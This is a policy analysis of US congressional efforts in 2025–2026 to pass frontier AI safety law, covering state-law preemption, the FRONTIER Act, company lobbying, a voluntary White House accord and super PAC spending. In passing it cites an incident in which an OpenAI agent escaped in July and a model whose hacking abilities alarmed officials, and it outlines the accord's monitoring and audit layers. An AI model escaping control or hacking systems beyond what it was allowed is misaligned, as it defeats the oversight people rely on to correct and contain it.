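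Time was short, but leaders had some choice about how to use it. In the September week that was supposedly too late for safety rules, the House found time for the Ratepayer Protection Act. After the election, both chambers passed the permitting law, which the president signed on December 3. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which also had the FRONTIER Act, had been working on permitting for the whole two years, according to its *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026). That work probably took staff time and attention that AI safety could have used, but nobody on the committee seems to have described the choice in those terms. In mid-November, the law firm Crowell & Moring forecast in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the lame-duck session would act on chip exports and leave frontier safety to the next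 Congress.

Committee jurisdiction shaped the House bills, since the sponsors split their draft to avoid having it referred to eight committees. Jurisdiction explains less about what happened afterwards, because the FRONTIER Act went to only two committees, one of which had just approved eleven AI bills. In the Senate, one committee was responsible, and its chair was one of the negotiators.

The White House has publicly opposed strict AI rules, but its effect on these bills is harder to establish. On September 14, after several AI company leaders had called for slower development, Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a "hoax". Later that month he signed a voluntary accord with the companies, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing" and bristled at anything that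 might hinder the industry. He did not threaten to veto a particular bill in any of these statements.

The timing also counts against blaming Trump for the Senate's failure. Cantwell raised her concerns five days before his post, and the disagreements were public by September 11. Thune, the Republican who had most to lose by crossing the president, had joined the talks anyway. The case for blaming Trump is stronger in the House, because Johnson decided which bills reached the floor and had little reason to schedule one that Trump might dislike. But that is an inference from Johnson's incentives, and the reason he gave was that Congress should not hurry.

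The approaching election probably also discouraged compromise. Democrats who expected to be in the majority by January could hope for a stronger bill by waiting, and Trahan's rewriting fits this explanation. Cantwell's conduct might too, though she may just have thought the September text was too weak. Republicans had an incentive to settle while they still chaired the committees, which may be partly why Cruz said he was frustrated.

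## Must a federal safety law override state laws?

Congress could pass an AI safety law without overriding state laws. If a federal statute does not mention state laws, they stay in force unless a company cannot obey both federal and state law, and a company can usually file one report with the federal government and another with California. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, recommended a similar approach at a debate on December 1, in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and leave the courts to resolve direct conflicts.

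The reason for a federal law to override state laws is political. AI companies and many Republicans want a single national rulebook, and supporters of safety duties have nothing more valuable to offer them.

### What the states and the companies have at stake

Three states have laws aimed at frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois adds independent audits. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes their transparency rules as substantially identical and not very demanding. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a short, general plan, and the state has no realistic way to make it write a better one. In Illinois, developers will pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules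 for them, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble.

Safety advocates value state laws partly because legislators can strengthen them quickly. California can tighten SB 53 in any year by a simple majority vote, while passing a new federal statute might take a decade.

The companies object to the number of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the association's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much he assumes state laws slow adoption. As a more concrete example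 of the problem, the association's president, Matt Schruers, cites laws that require websites to verify users' ages and others that restrict the personal data needed to do it.

Hardly any of the 131 state laws concern catastrophic risk. A federal clause limited to frontier safety would therefore override three similar laws and leave nearly all of the patchwork that companies complain about. Removing that patchwork would also require overriding laws on children's safety, privacy and discrimination, whose supporters have little to gain from audits of frontier models. Every proposal since 2025 has faced this problem.

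### Attempts that offered no safety duties in return

In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Republicans used this bill because its budget procedure avoids the filibuster. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the clause to federal broadband money to fit the procedure's rules. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the opponents. Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the clause. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the clause voted to delete it once they knew they had lost.

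House leaders tried again that autumn to put preemption language in the defense bill, and Trump publicly urged them on. Mike Rogers resisted the language because the "four corners" disagreed about it, and the final bill left it out.

On December 11, 2025, Trump instead signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, as Butler argued at the time. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement treating laws like Colorado's AI Act as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation, and EPIC replied that the commission lacked the authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*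 (2026).

Pressure from the administration has probably had some effect on state laws. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC said the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a frontier safety bill proposed by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, HB 286, cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the state Senate. Either outcome might have happened without federal pressure, and Colorado's law already had many critics in the state.

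On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers welcomed the framework, while EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion". The framework gave advocates of binding safety duties little reason to negotiate. Blackburn had meanwhile moved towards a compromise. The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a bill that combines a duty of care for AI developers with a promise, in the bill's full name, to end "regulatory interstate chaos".

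### The three-year freeze

Obernolte, who had supported the ten-year moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept some form of preemption. Trahan agreed after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, combined safety duties with the three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

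The sponsors presented this as a narrow exchange. In a Q&A, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ones the draft would "federalize" and said state attorneys general would keep enforcement powers.

Bullock thought courts would read the clause more broadly. He compared its phrase, "specifically regulating", with the wording of older statutes. Some override any state law "relating to" a subject, which is very broad, while the federal spam law overrides only state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. "Specifically regulating" falls somewhere between the two, and no court has interpreted it. Judges have tended to look at what a state law does in practice, to stop states from getting around Congress by rewording their laws. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain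 pork because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate in that way.

By the same reasoning, the draft could override a state rule for chatbot companies if they could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thought this might happen to Idaho's chatbot safety law. He was more confident that the draft would override some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions and a Texas ban on developing AI systems that impersonate children in sexual conversations.

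Bullock still called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, and wanted its sponsors to fix it. Federal agencies have far more money and expertise than any state, and can write detailed rules and update them. They also need years to build that capacity, so Bullock wanted Congress to start before a crisis. He proposed that federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports replace state rules on those subjects only. Without that change, he judged the draft worse than no law, mainly because it would block laws that states might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029.

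A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress on June 16 to remove the freeze. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They wrote that technology companies "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", which was also Bullock's concern. The signers included Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed. Massachusetts legislators raised their concerns with Trahan directly, and one warned that a federal framework could weaken the state's privacy protections.

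Industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Unions opposed it even though it left states free to regulate how employers use AI. They had reason to doubt that a court would draw the line between developing AI and using it where the sponsors did, because the California privacy rules that Bullock expected the draft to override cover decisions about hiring and pay.

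### Section 9(b)

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, came close to Bullock's one-for-one exchange. Its override is in Section 9(b) of the text, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). No state or local government could adopt or enforce any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers with respect to any Covered Subject Area". There are three such areas:

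- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification of how they manage those risks
- reports of safety incidents to a government

States could still have four kinds of law: general laws that do not target AI developers, laws regulating the businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors from harm by AI systems, and rules for state agencies' own use of AI.

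The word "new" could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, in which case SB 53 would survive, or it could mean obligations beyond the federal ones. The ban covers enforcing state laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that Congress would be displacing existing laws, and the July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. But judges increasingly decide such questions from a statute's own words, and the summary is not part of the statute.

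The third area, incident reporting, is also wider than the other two. Section 9(b) covers disclosure and audit rules only if they concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by reference to frontier models. Incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no such limit. Suppose a state required the maker of a diagnostic tool for hospitals to report failures of its safety checks. The tool might be far too small to count as a frontier model, so the company would have no federal duty to report, yet it could argue that Section 9(b) blocked the state's rule. A court might reject that argument because the paragraph's heading refers to "frontier AI". This broad wording is probably one of the drafting problems that worried Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which warned that the clause might reach laws protecting patients and consumers.

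ARI also objected to the timing. Section 9(b) would override state laws immediately, but the federal system of licensed verifiers would take years to set up. Section 9(b) is also narrower than the June freeze but has no end date, whereas the freeze would have ended after three years. Congress could keep state laws in force until the federal rules take effect, and add an expiry date to Section 9(b).

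*Congress moves at tech pace*, whose author broadly supports the bill, describes a different risk. Companies might challenge the federal disclosure duties in court as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts usually strike out only the unconstitutional part of a statute, so the override could survive without the duties, leaving companies free of both the federal duties and the state ones. A sentence in the bill making the override depend on the duties would prevent this.

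### One Utah bill under both versions

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of her revised bill, which turns Section 9(b) into a federal minimum that allows stricter state laws. By the end of November she had not published the full text. Fiefia's HB 286 is a useful test case for the two versions because he plans to reintroduce it in Utah's next session. The Utah bill uses the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act and places its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue.

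| Provision of HB 286 | July version, Section 9(b) | November version, federal minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Blocked | Stands if more protective than the federal rule |
| Report incidents to a Utah office within 15 days | Blocked | Unclear |
| The same report, if Utah cut the deadline to 24 hours | Blocked | Probably stands |
| Child protection plan for large chatbots | Probably stands, because it protects minors | Stands |
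| Whistleblowers' right to sue | Probably stands, because it is outside the three areas | Stands |

The July version would bar Utah from setting a reporting deadline shorter than the federal bill's 72 hours. The November version would allow one, so under a hypothetical 24-hour state deadline, a company would have to tell Utah two days before it had to tell the Commerce Department.

Utah's actual 15-day deadline is harder to classify. It is longer than the federal one, which makes it look weaker, but Utah's rule would send reports to a state office that might otherwise receive none. The July bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive federal reports, so one judge might decide that Utah's rule added nothing, while another could decide that having a second office read the reports was an extra protection.

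A federal minimum is easiest to apply when the rules are numbers, as with the minimum wage, where a state's $15 is clearly higher than the federal $7.25. Safety plans can't be ranked on a single scale, because one state might require more detail about biological weapons and another more about cybersecurity. The difficulty is manageable, since federal health privacy rules have worked as a minimum for more than 20 years, with a definition of which state laws count as "more stringent". Trahan's final text would need a similar definition, or courts would have to supply one.

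A federal minimum might be less of a burden for frontier developers than it sounds. A company that publishes a single safety plan for the whole country can write it to satisfy the strictest state, and the next state's law adds little cost unless its demands conflict with the first. Companies would mainly lose predictability, because any state could raise the standard in any year. Schruers said at the December debate that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the question was whether companies had a harmonized national approach. His association was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in July praising the bill, although that version went further toward harmonizing the rules than the November one.

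### The case for a trade

A few months after the Senate struck the moratorium, Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy, proposed overriding some state AI laws in return for federal safety rules based largely on SB 53. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Anton Leicht agreed with the approach but thought it offered advocates too little. He argued that they already had SB 53 and Congress seemed unlikely to take it away, so a federal copy was not worth a quarrel with their allies. He thought they should get at least light testing of models before release, or some regulation of the companies themselves.

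Leicht argued for hurrying because he thought public concern about AI would not help frontier safety. Voters worry about jobs and children, and politicians can respond with laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk. Unions, child safety groups and safety advocates were easy to unite against a ten-year moratorium because it threatened all their plans, but uniting them behind a particular bill would be much harder. If a frontier safety clause were part of somebody else's bill, negotiators would drop it first to satisfy a company or a wavering senator. Leicht therefore expected both safety advocates and their industry opponents to lose influence, and advised them to reach a deal before that happened.

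He wanted a deliberately lopsided deal, with strong but narrow safety rules and an override that covered some subjects besides frontier safety, so that companies got relief from at least part of the patchwork of state laws. He also thought the talks should begin in private, because safety groups that seemed willing to trade would anger their allies if the talks failed, and might look desperate to the other side.

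Leicht underestimated how much attention frontier risk would get. Mythos and the escape of OpenAI's agent in July gave members of Congress specific incidents to cite, and the June draft already included licensed auditors, which went well beyond SB 53. Advocates who had turned down Ball's terms were offered better ones within about nine months, but no offer became law. Trahan may soon test Leicht's prediction that a bill from one party would fail in the Senate even if Democrats won the midterms.

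His point about leverage is harder to dismiss. Section 9(b) covers roughly what the bill itself regulates. Bullock thought that exchange was fair, but Leicht thought it would not interest companies enough. If Leicht is right, supporters of the narrow version have given up the broad coalition's goodwill without gaining much support from industry. Some developers support the FRONTIER Act's approach, but they may want federal rules for other reasons, such as protection from sudden federal orders.

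### Does opposition teach lawmakers to stay away?

Many safety groups rejected the June draft outright, and ARI ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, the advertisements linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and did not discuss the draft's safety provisions. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht thinks lawmakers who care about catastrophic risk, but disagree with the coalition about privacy or copyright, will see that proposing a compromise brings an advertising campaign, and may decide to leave the subject alone.

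He concedes that the draft was probably never going to pass and that the safety groups had defensible reasons: they believed time was on their side, and their allies in the unions and child safety groups would never have accepted the exchange. Their strongest reply, as he presents it, is that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and no Democrat can build a majority against those allies. Bullock, writing in the same month, argues from the text that a bill that overrode child safety laws without replacing them was bound to meet opposition from people who care about children's safety, whatever the safety groups did.

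Events since June mostly count against Leicht's prediction. Trahan kept working on the subject, and seven weeks later she introduced a bill with a much narrower override and four more sponsors. ARI said the sponsors had addressed some of its critical concerns. In November she conceded the rest of the argument. According to Lau and colleagues, more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that month. The advertisements therefore do not seem to have scared members away from AI safety in general.

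None of this rules out the effect Leicht describes, because members who decide not to sponsor a bill rarely announce it, and joining a caucus takes little political capital. Lawmakers may have learned to avoid preemption in particular, which would suit the House coalition but make it harder to find 60 votes in the Senate.

### Two privacy bills

Congress has already tried this exchange with privacy law. In 2022 the American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have limited the personal data that companies collect and given people some rights to sue. In return it would have overridden most state privacy laws. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it in July by 53 votes to 2, with two California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, voting against it.

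California had the strongest state privacy law, which voters had expanded in a 2020 ballot measure, and a new agency to enforce it. The agency and Governor Gavin Newsom objected to the federal bill. In September Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, said that it did not guarantee Californians the same protections, and the House never voted on it. Besides the dispute over overriding state laws, the bill faced an obstacle in the Senate, where Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak and did not take it up. Pelosi might have found floor time for the bill if it had been certain to pass the Senate.

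Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of Energy and Commerce, tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that in June the sponsors deleted a section that would have barred companies from using personal data to discriminate and required them to check their algorithms. The change was meant to satisfy Republicans, but it drove away civil rights groups. House Republican leaders still opposed the bill, and a week later the committee cancelled its markup just before it was due to start. Preemption mattered less this time than the right to sue and the loss of the civil rights provisions, so no single cause explains both failures.

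Delay made this exchange harder for privacy law. Five states had broad privacy laws when the committee voted in 2022, and about 19 did by the end of 2024. Each new one gave another state's members of Congress a law to defend and gave companies more reason to want an override. Frontier safety laws could spread too, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. The three existing safety laws resemble each other more than the privacy laws did, which should make a common federal standard easier to write if Congress acts before other states pass laws that differ.

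The Speaker's position is the most direct parallel with 2022, when a Speaker from California would not bring to the floor a bill that weakened her state's privacy law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, represents Brooklyn, and New York has its own AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

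## What have AI companies asked of Congress?

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, as Bellan and Zeff (2025) reported in *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and said that states should keep passing their own in the meantime. Most other AI companies have changed their positions less. They say they want one national standard but disagree about what it should require. None of the praise that Lori Trahan's office collected for the FRONTIER Act in July came from an AI developer.

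### OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. By July 2026 the company had come to favour "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar safeguards and Congress later makes them national. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, set out the idea in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to add requirements to SB 53, a law the company had originally opposed.

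*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published on September 9, asked Congress for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents. Lehane wanted these duties to apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories. He wrote that "Congress should act before it adjourns," which gave it until December.

Lehane's timing was good, because senators from both parties seemed about to introduce a bill that week. He wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". But he named neither the Senate bill nor the FRONTIER Act, which was then seven weeks old, so Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar couldn't tell hesitant colleagues that OpenAI accepted a particular text. Within a week, the chance of action before the election was gone.

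OpenAI's detailed proposal, a blueprint from June, had a related weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the blueprint's obligations have to be met in sequence, and that it leaves out the early steps. Audits and comparable safety reports depend on those steps, so Congress could enact the whole list and still have no working audits.

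Anthropic has supported binding rules for longer, but it too has tried to soften a bill. In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures from developers of the most expensive models. Anthropic offered to support the bill if he amended it. Lovely's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* reports that the company mainly wanted to stop the state from penalizing developers before harm occurred, and that it got most of what it wanted on this point. It also asked for weaker whistleblower protections and optional audits, but didn't get either. In 2025 Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state laws and endorsed SB 53. These positions are consistent if the company wants regulation but prefers duties to publish and report over the risk of lawsuits.

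### Companies that want a lighter law

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI start-ups, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen supported the ten-year ban. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes that developers disclose who built a model, when they released it, what it is for and which languages it supports. A federal office could test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The plan would not require developers to undergo audits, report incidents or fix problems the tests found. Congress would regulate how companies develop models, and states would regulate harmful uses. The draft Great American AI Act proposed much the same division in June, but in exchange for safety duties.

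The trade association CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, has put much of its effort into stopping state bills. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA testified against Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May. The governor signed the bill.

Industry groups have also been unenthusiastic about federal bills that would give them part of what they want. The law firm Covington & Burling found in July that many of them had not embraced the June draft, according to PYMNTS's *Bipartisan AI Bill Is Getting Preempted by Bipartisan Resistance*. The draft's three-year freeze covered only state laws on developing models, and some businesses also wanted relief from state laws on how people use AI.

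Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those pushing for a federal law that would ban state AI laws outright. This no longer fits OpenAI, which now supports the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The claim is more plausible for Meta, which offered to stop fighting the Kids Online Safety Act in return for immunity from state-law claims.

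Nvidia's main concern is selling chips, and it has lobbied against export limits more visibly than on safety rules. In July it joined Microsoft and others in the Open Secure AI Alliance, Tech Policy Press reported. The alliance's members promise to build and share open tools for responsible AI, but nobody can enforce that promise.

The FRONTIER Act's early support came from research, policy and advocacy groups, not AI developers. *What They're Saying*, published by sponsor Lori Trahan's office, quotes people from nine such groups, several of whom asked for changes. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. The developers' absence from the list doesn't prove that they opposed the bill, since the list appeared less than a week after the bill and a sponsor's office chooses whom to quote. But a supportive quote would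 have been an easy way for a developer to help the bill.

### What the companies spend

Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying spending every quarter. The 2025 figures below for Meta, Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft come from a count by Issue One, a group that works on money in politics, as reported by Particle.news and Raw Story. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* gives the 2025 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The 2026 figures for Anthropic and Nvidia are calculated from other reported totals and growth rates.

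| Company | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $3.6 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $2.7 million |
| Nvidia | Almost $5 million | About $1.4 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | About $1.9 million |
| OpenAI | Almost $3 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Nvidia spent $2.2 million, Anthropic $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million, each a record for that company (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, 2026). By the end of September, Anthropic had spent about $5.6 million that year and OpenAI about $3.8 million, both already more than in all of 2025.

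Companies' lobbying figures are only roughly comparable. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the amounts in their filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia using a definition of lobbying from tax law, while the other two use the one in the lobbying law.

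A larger limitation is that companies report which bills they lobbied on but not which side they took. Anthropic's third-quarter filing lists the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, the chip limits in the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Ratepayer Protection Act. OpenAI's lists safety oversight, cybersecurity tests of frontier models and copyright. Neither filing shows whether the company asked for a stronger or weaker bill, or how much of its lobbying money went to safety. Meta's spending total also covers issues from children's safety to chip exports.

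### Slowing down, and the White House accord

In mid-September, Altman wrote that OpenAI would slow AI development without waiting for Congress, and that pacing was not the same as stopping (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*). Several other company heads called for a slower pace that month. According to AP, many AI leaders said governments could help supervise development, but it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

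A company that slows its AI development alone may lose customers to its rivals, and if it agrees with them to slow down together, it may break antitrust law. A law that bound every developer would remove both problems, so even a purely self-interested company could want one. OpenAI has lobbied for something narrower, antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors, which is close to the exemption that senators put into their defense bill.

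On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again, and an independent board committee will receive the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

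On December 3 the White House added deadlines. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for the internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. The accord includes no common testing method or government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act, July version |
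|---|---|---|
| Outside check | An auditor or evaluator for each company | A yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |
| Who receives the findings | A committee of the company's board | The verifier reports to the company and the Commerce Department together |
| Incident reports to the government | None | Within 72 hours |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

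The accord could make a law harder to pass. A senator who would rather not vote on AI safety can say that the companies already have auditors and deserve time to show results. Something similar may have happened with cybersecurity, where a voluntary framework in 2013 was followed by a 2015 law with no binding standards. The industry's opposition to binding standards could also explain why the law had none.

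But the accord could also make a statute easier to pass. Its signers accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a bill's sponsor can quote that to them in a hearing. Companies that have already hired auditors will find it harder to argue that audits are impractical, and what they paid will show roughly what an audit costs. In 2012, the Chamber of Commerce feared that voluntary cybersecurity standards would have a similar effect.

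If a company publicly broke the accord, sponsors could cite the breach as an example of what happens without penalties. But auditors will report to the company's own board, so Congress may never learn of a breach. Members could at least ask each company in January whether it met the December deadline, which auditor it hired and what that auditor may publish.

### Does Congress or the industry stop AI bills?

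Andreessen Horowitz's *How an AI Bill Becomes a Law* notes that members of Congress introduced more than 100 AI bills in two years, and that only one, the Take It Down Act, became law as a standalone bill. The firm blames divided committee jurisdiction, scarce floor time and the filibuster. It adds that a Speaker rarely schedules a bill that most of the majority party dislikes, even if it could pass with votes from the other party. It argues that lobbying can't be the basic cause, because bills with support from both parties and no organized industry opposition also struggle.

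The journalist Garrison Lovely blames the companies. In August 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, eight of the state's Democrats in the US House asked Newsom to veto it, which he did that September. Lovely pointed out that many of the eight had received large sums from the technology industry. Wiener told Lovely that he would prefer "one strong federal law" but had heard the argument for leaving the subject to Washington before. Telephone and cable companies made it when he wrote California's net neutrality law, although in his view they were the ones stopping Congress from acting.

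Lovely concluded that Democrats would probably have blocked a binding federal law too. But Scott Peters, one of the eight who signed the letter, was an original sponsor of the FRONTIER Act two years later. He may have changed his mind as the models improved, or he may always have thought that Congress should set such rules. Either way, his opposition to a state bill was a poor guide to his position on a federal one.

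Both accounts predict that most AI safety bills will fail, so the number of failed bills can't show which account is right. Bills that companies do not oppose are better evidence. The House Science Committee's eleven AI bills, most of them about research, standards and education, had not reached the floor by mid-September, as Andreessen Horowitz would expect. Similarly, the Kids Online Safety Act was still not law in December, although Meta had dropped its opposition in June. Before that, however, companies had helped to keep the bill off the House floor, as Lovely would expect.

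*From Proposals to Enactment*, a poster by Khan and colleagues on federal AI bills, relied on Congress's public records. Those records do not show who lobbied against which bills, so the poster's results can't rule out lobbying as a cause of the bills' fate. Some states require more disclosure. Colorado, for example, makes lobbyists report whether they support or oppose a bill, so a researcher could compare what happens there to AI bills that lobbyists opposed and those they didn't.

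If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publicly endorsed the text of one bill before its markup in the next Congress, and their trade associations stayed quiet, a quick improvement in the bill's prospects would support Lovely's account. If the bill still stayed in committee for a year, that would suggest Andreessen Horowitz is right.

On current evidence, procedure probably explains why most AI bills die, while lobbying explains more about what the surviving bills contain. Wiener's amendments to SB 1047 replaced its "reasonable assurance" standard with the weaker "reasonable care" and removed a proposed regulator. Procedure also helps lobbyists, because a company needs to persuade only one committee chair or one senator to hold up a bill. Andreessen Horowitz is in a good position to know this, because a co-author of its essay used to manage the House floor for Steve Scalise, the majority leader,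 whose former aides lobbied for technology companies during the fight over children's safety.

### Would the rules protect large developers from smaller rivals?

Critics also suspect that companies asking for regulation want rules their competitors can't afford. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) notes that a well-funded laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. It adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally funds a political group that campaigns against state AI rules. Andreessen Horowitz, quoting a former White House official's line that "paperwork favors the powerful", also complains that such rules put start-ups at a disadvantage.

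Which companies a bill would burden depends on its thresholds. The June draft put its heaviest duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in yearly revenue, which Tech Policy Press expected to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold excludes nearly all start-ups, and a company above it needs a yearly auditor only if it has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The most intrusive duty, continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, applies only to companies with at least $10 billion in AI spending, so it would fall on the companies that critics suspect of wanting the rules.

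The change between June and July matters for one kind of challenger, a new laboratory that spends heavily but has little revenue. Suppose such a laboratory raises money from investors, spends $1.5 billion over three years and earns $60 million in revenue. It would have escaped the June draft's main duties, but it would need a safety plan and an auditor under the FRONTIER Act, which sets the revenue threshold for audits at $50 million. If the audits cost $5 million a year, they would make up 1 percent of its average annual spending, which is unlikely to keep it out of the market.

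Small companies have more reason to worry about how the bill counts the computing used to develop a model. The total includes the original training run and later changes a developer makes to an existing model. On one reading, a start-up that adapts someone else's very large open model would become a frontier developer. It would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, though it would not need an auditor. Congress could fix this drafting problem by counting only the computing that a company does itself.

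The under secretary could only raise the thresholds, not lower them. Safety advocates dislike this rule, but it would prevent officials from gradually extending the duties to smaller companies. A law that required a licence before release would be more open to the charge of favouring large companies, because they can wait months for approval while a start-up may run out of money. The FRONTIER Act contains no such licence. OpenAI's list comes closer to one, because it includes mandatory tests of whether a model behaves as intended before a developer may deploy it.

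## What does a lawmaker pay for backing an AI safety bill?

A member of Congress risks very little by cosponsoring an AI safety bill, but can risk a lot by leading the campaign for one. Opponents may pay for advertisements against the sponsor at the next election. The bill may also offend the president, party leaders, or a committee chair whose help the sponsor needs on other subjects. A sponsor who has promised a strict law will find it harder to accept a weaker one, and will share the blame if the law fails. The sponsor may also gain press attention, credit and votes.

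### Super PACs in the 2026 elections

Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with the candidates they support. Two super PAC networks fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave it $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Public First wants stricter oversight. Its nonprofit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

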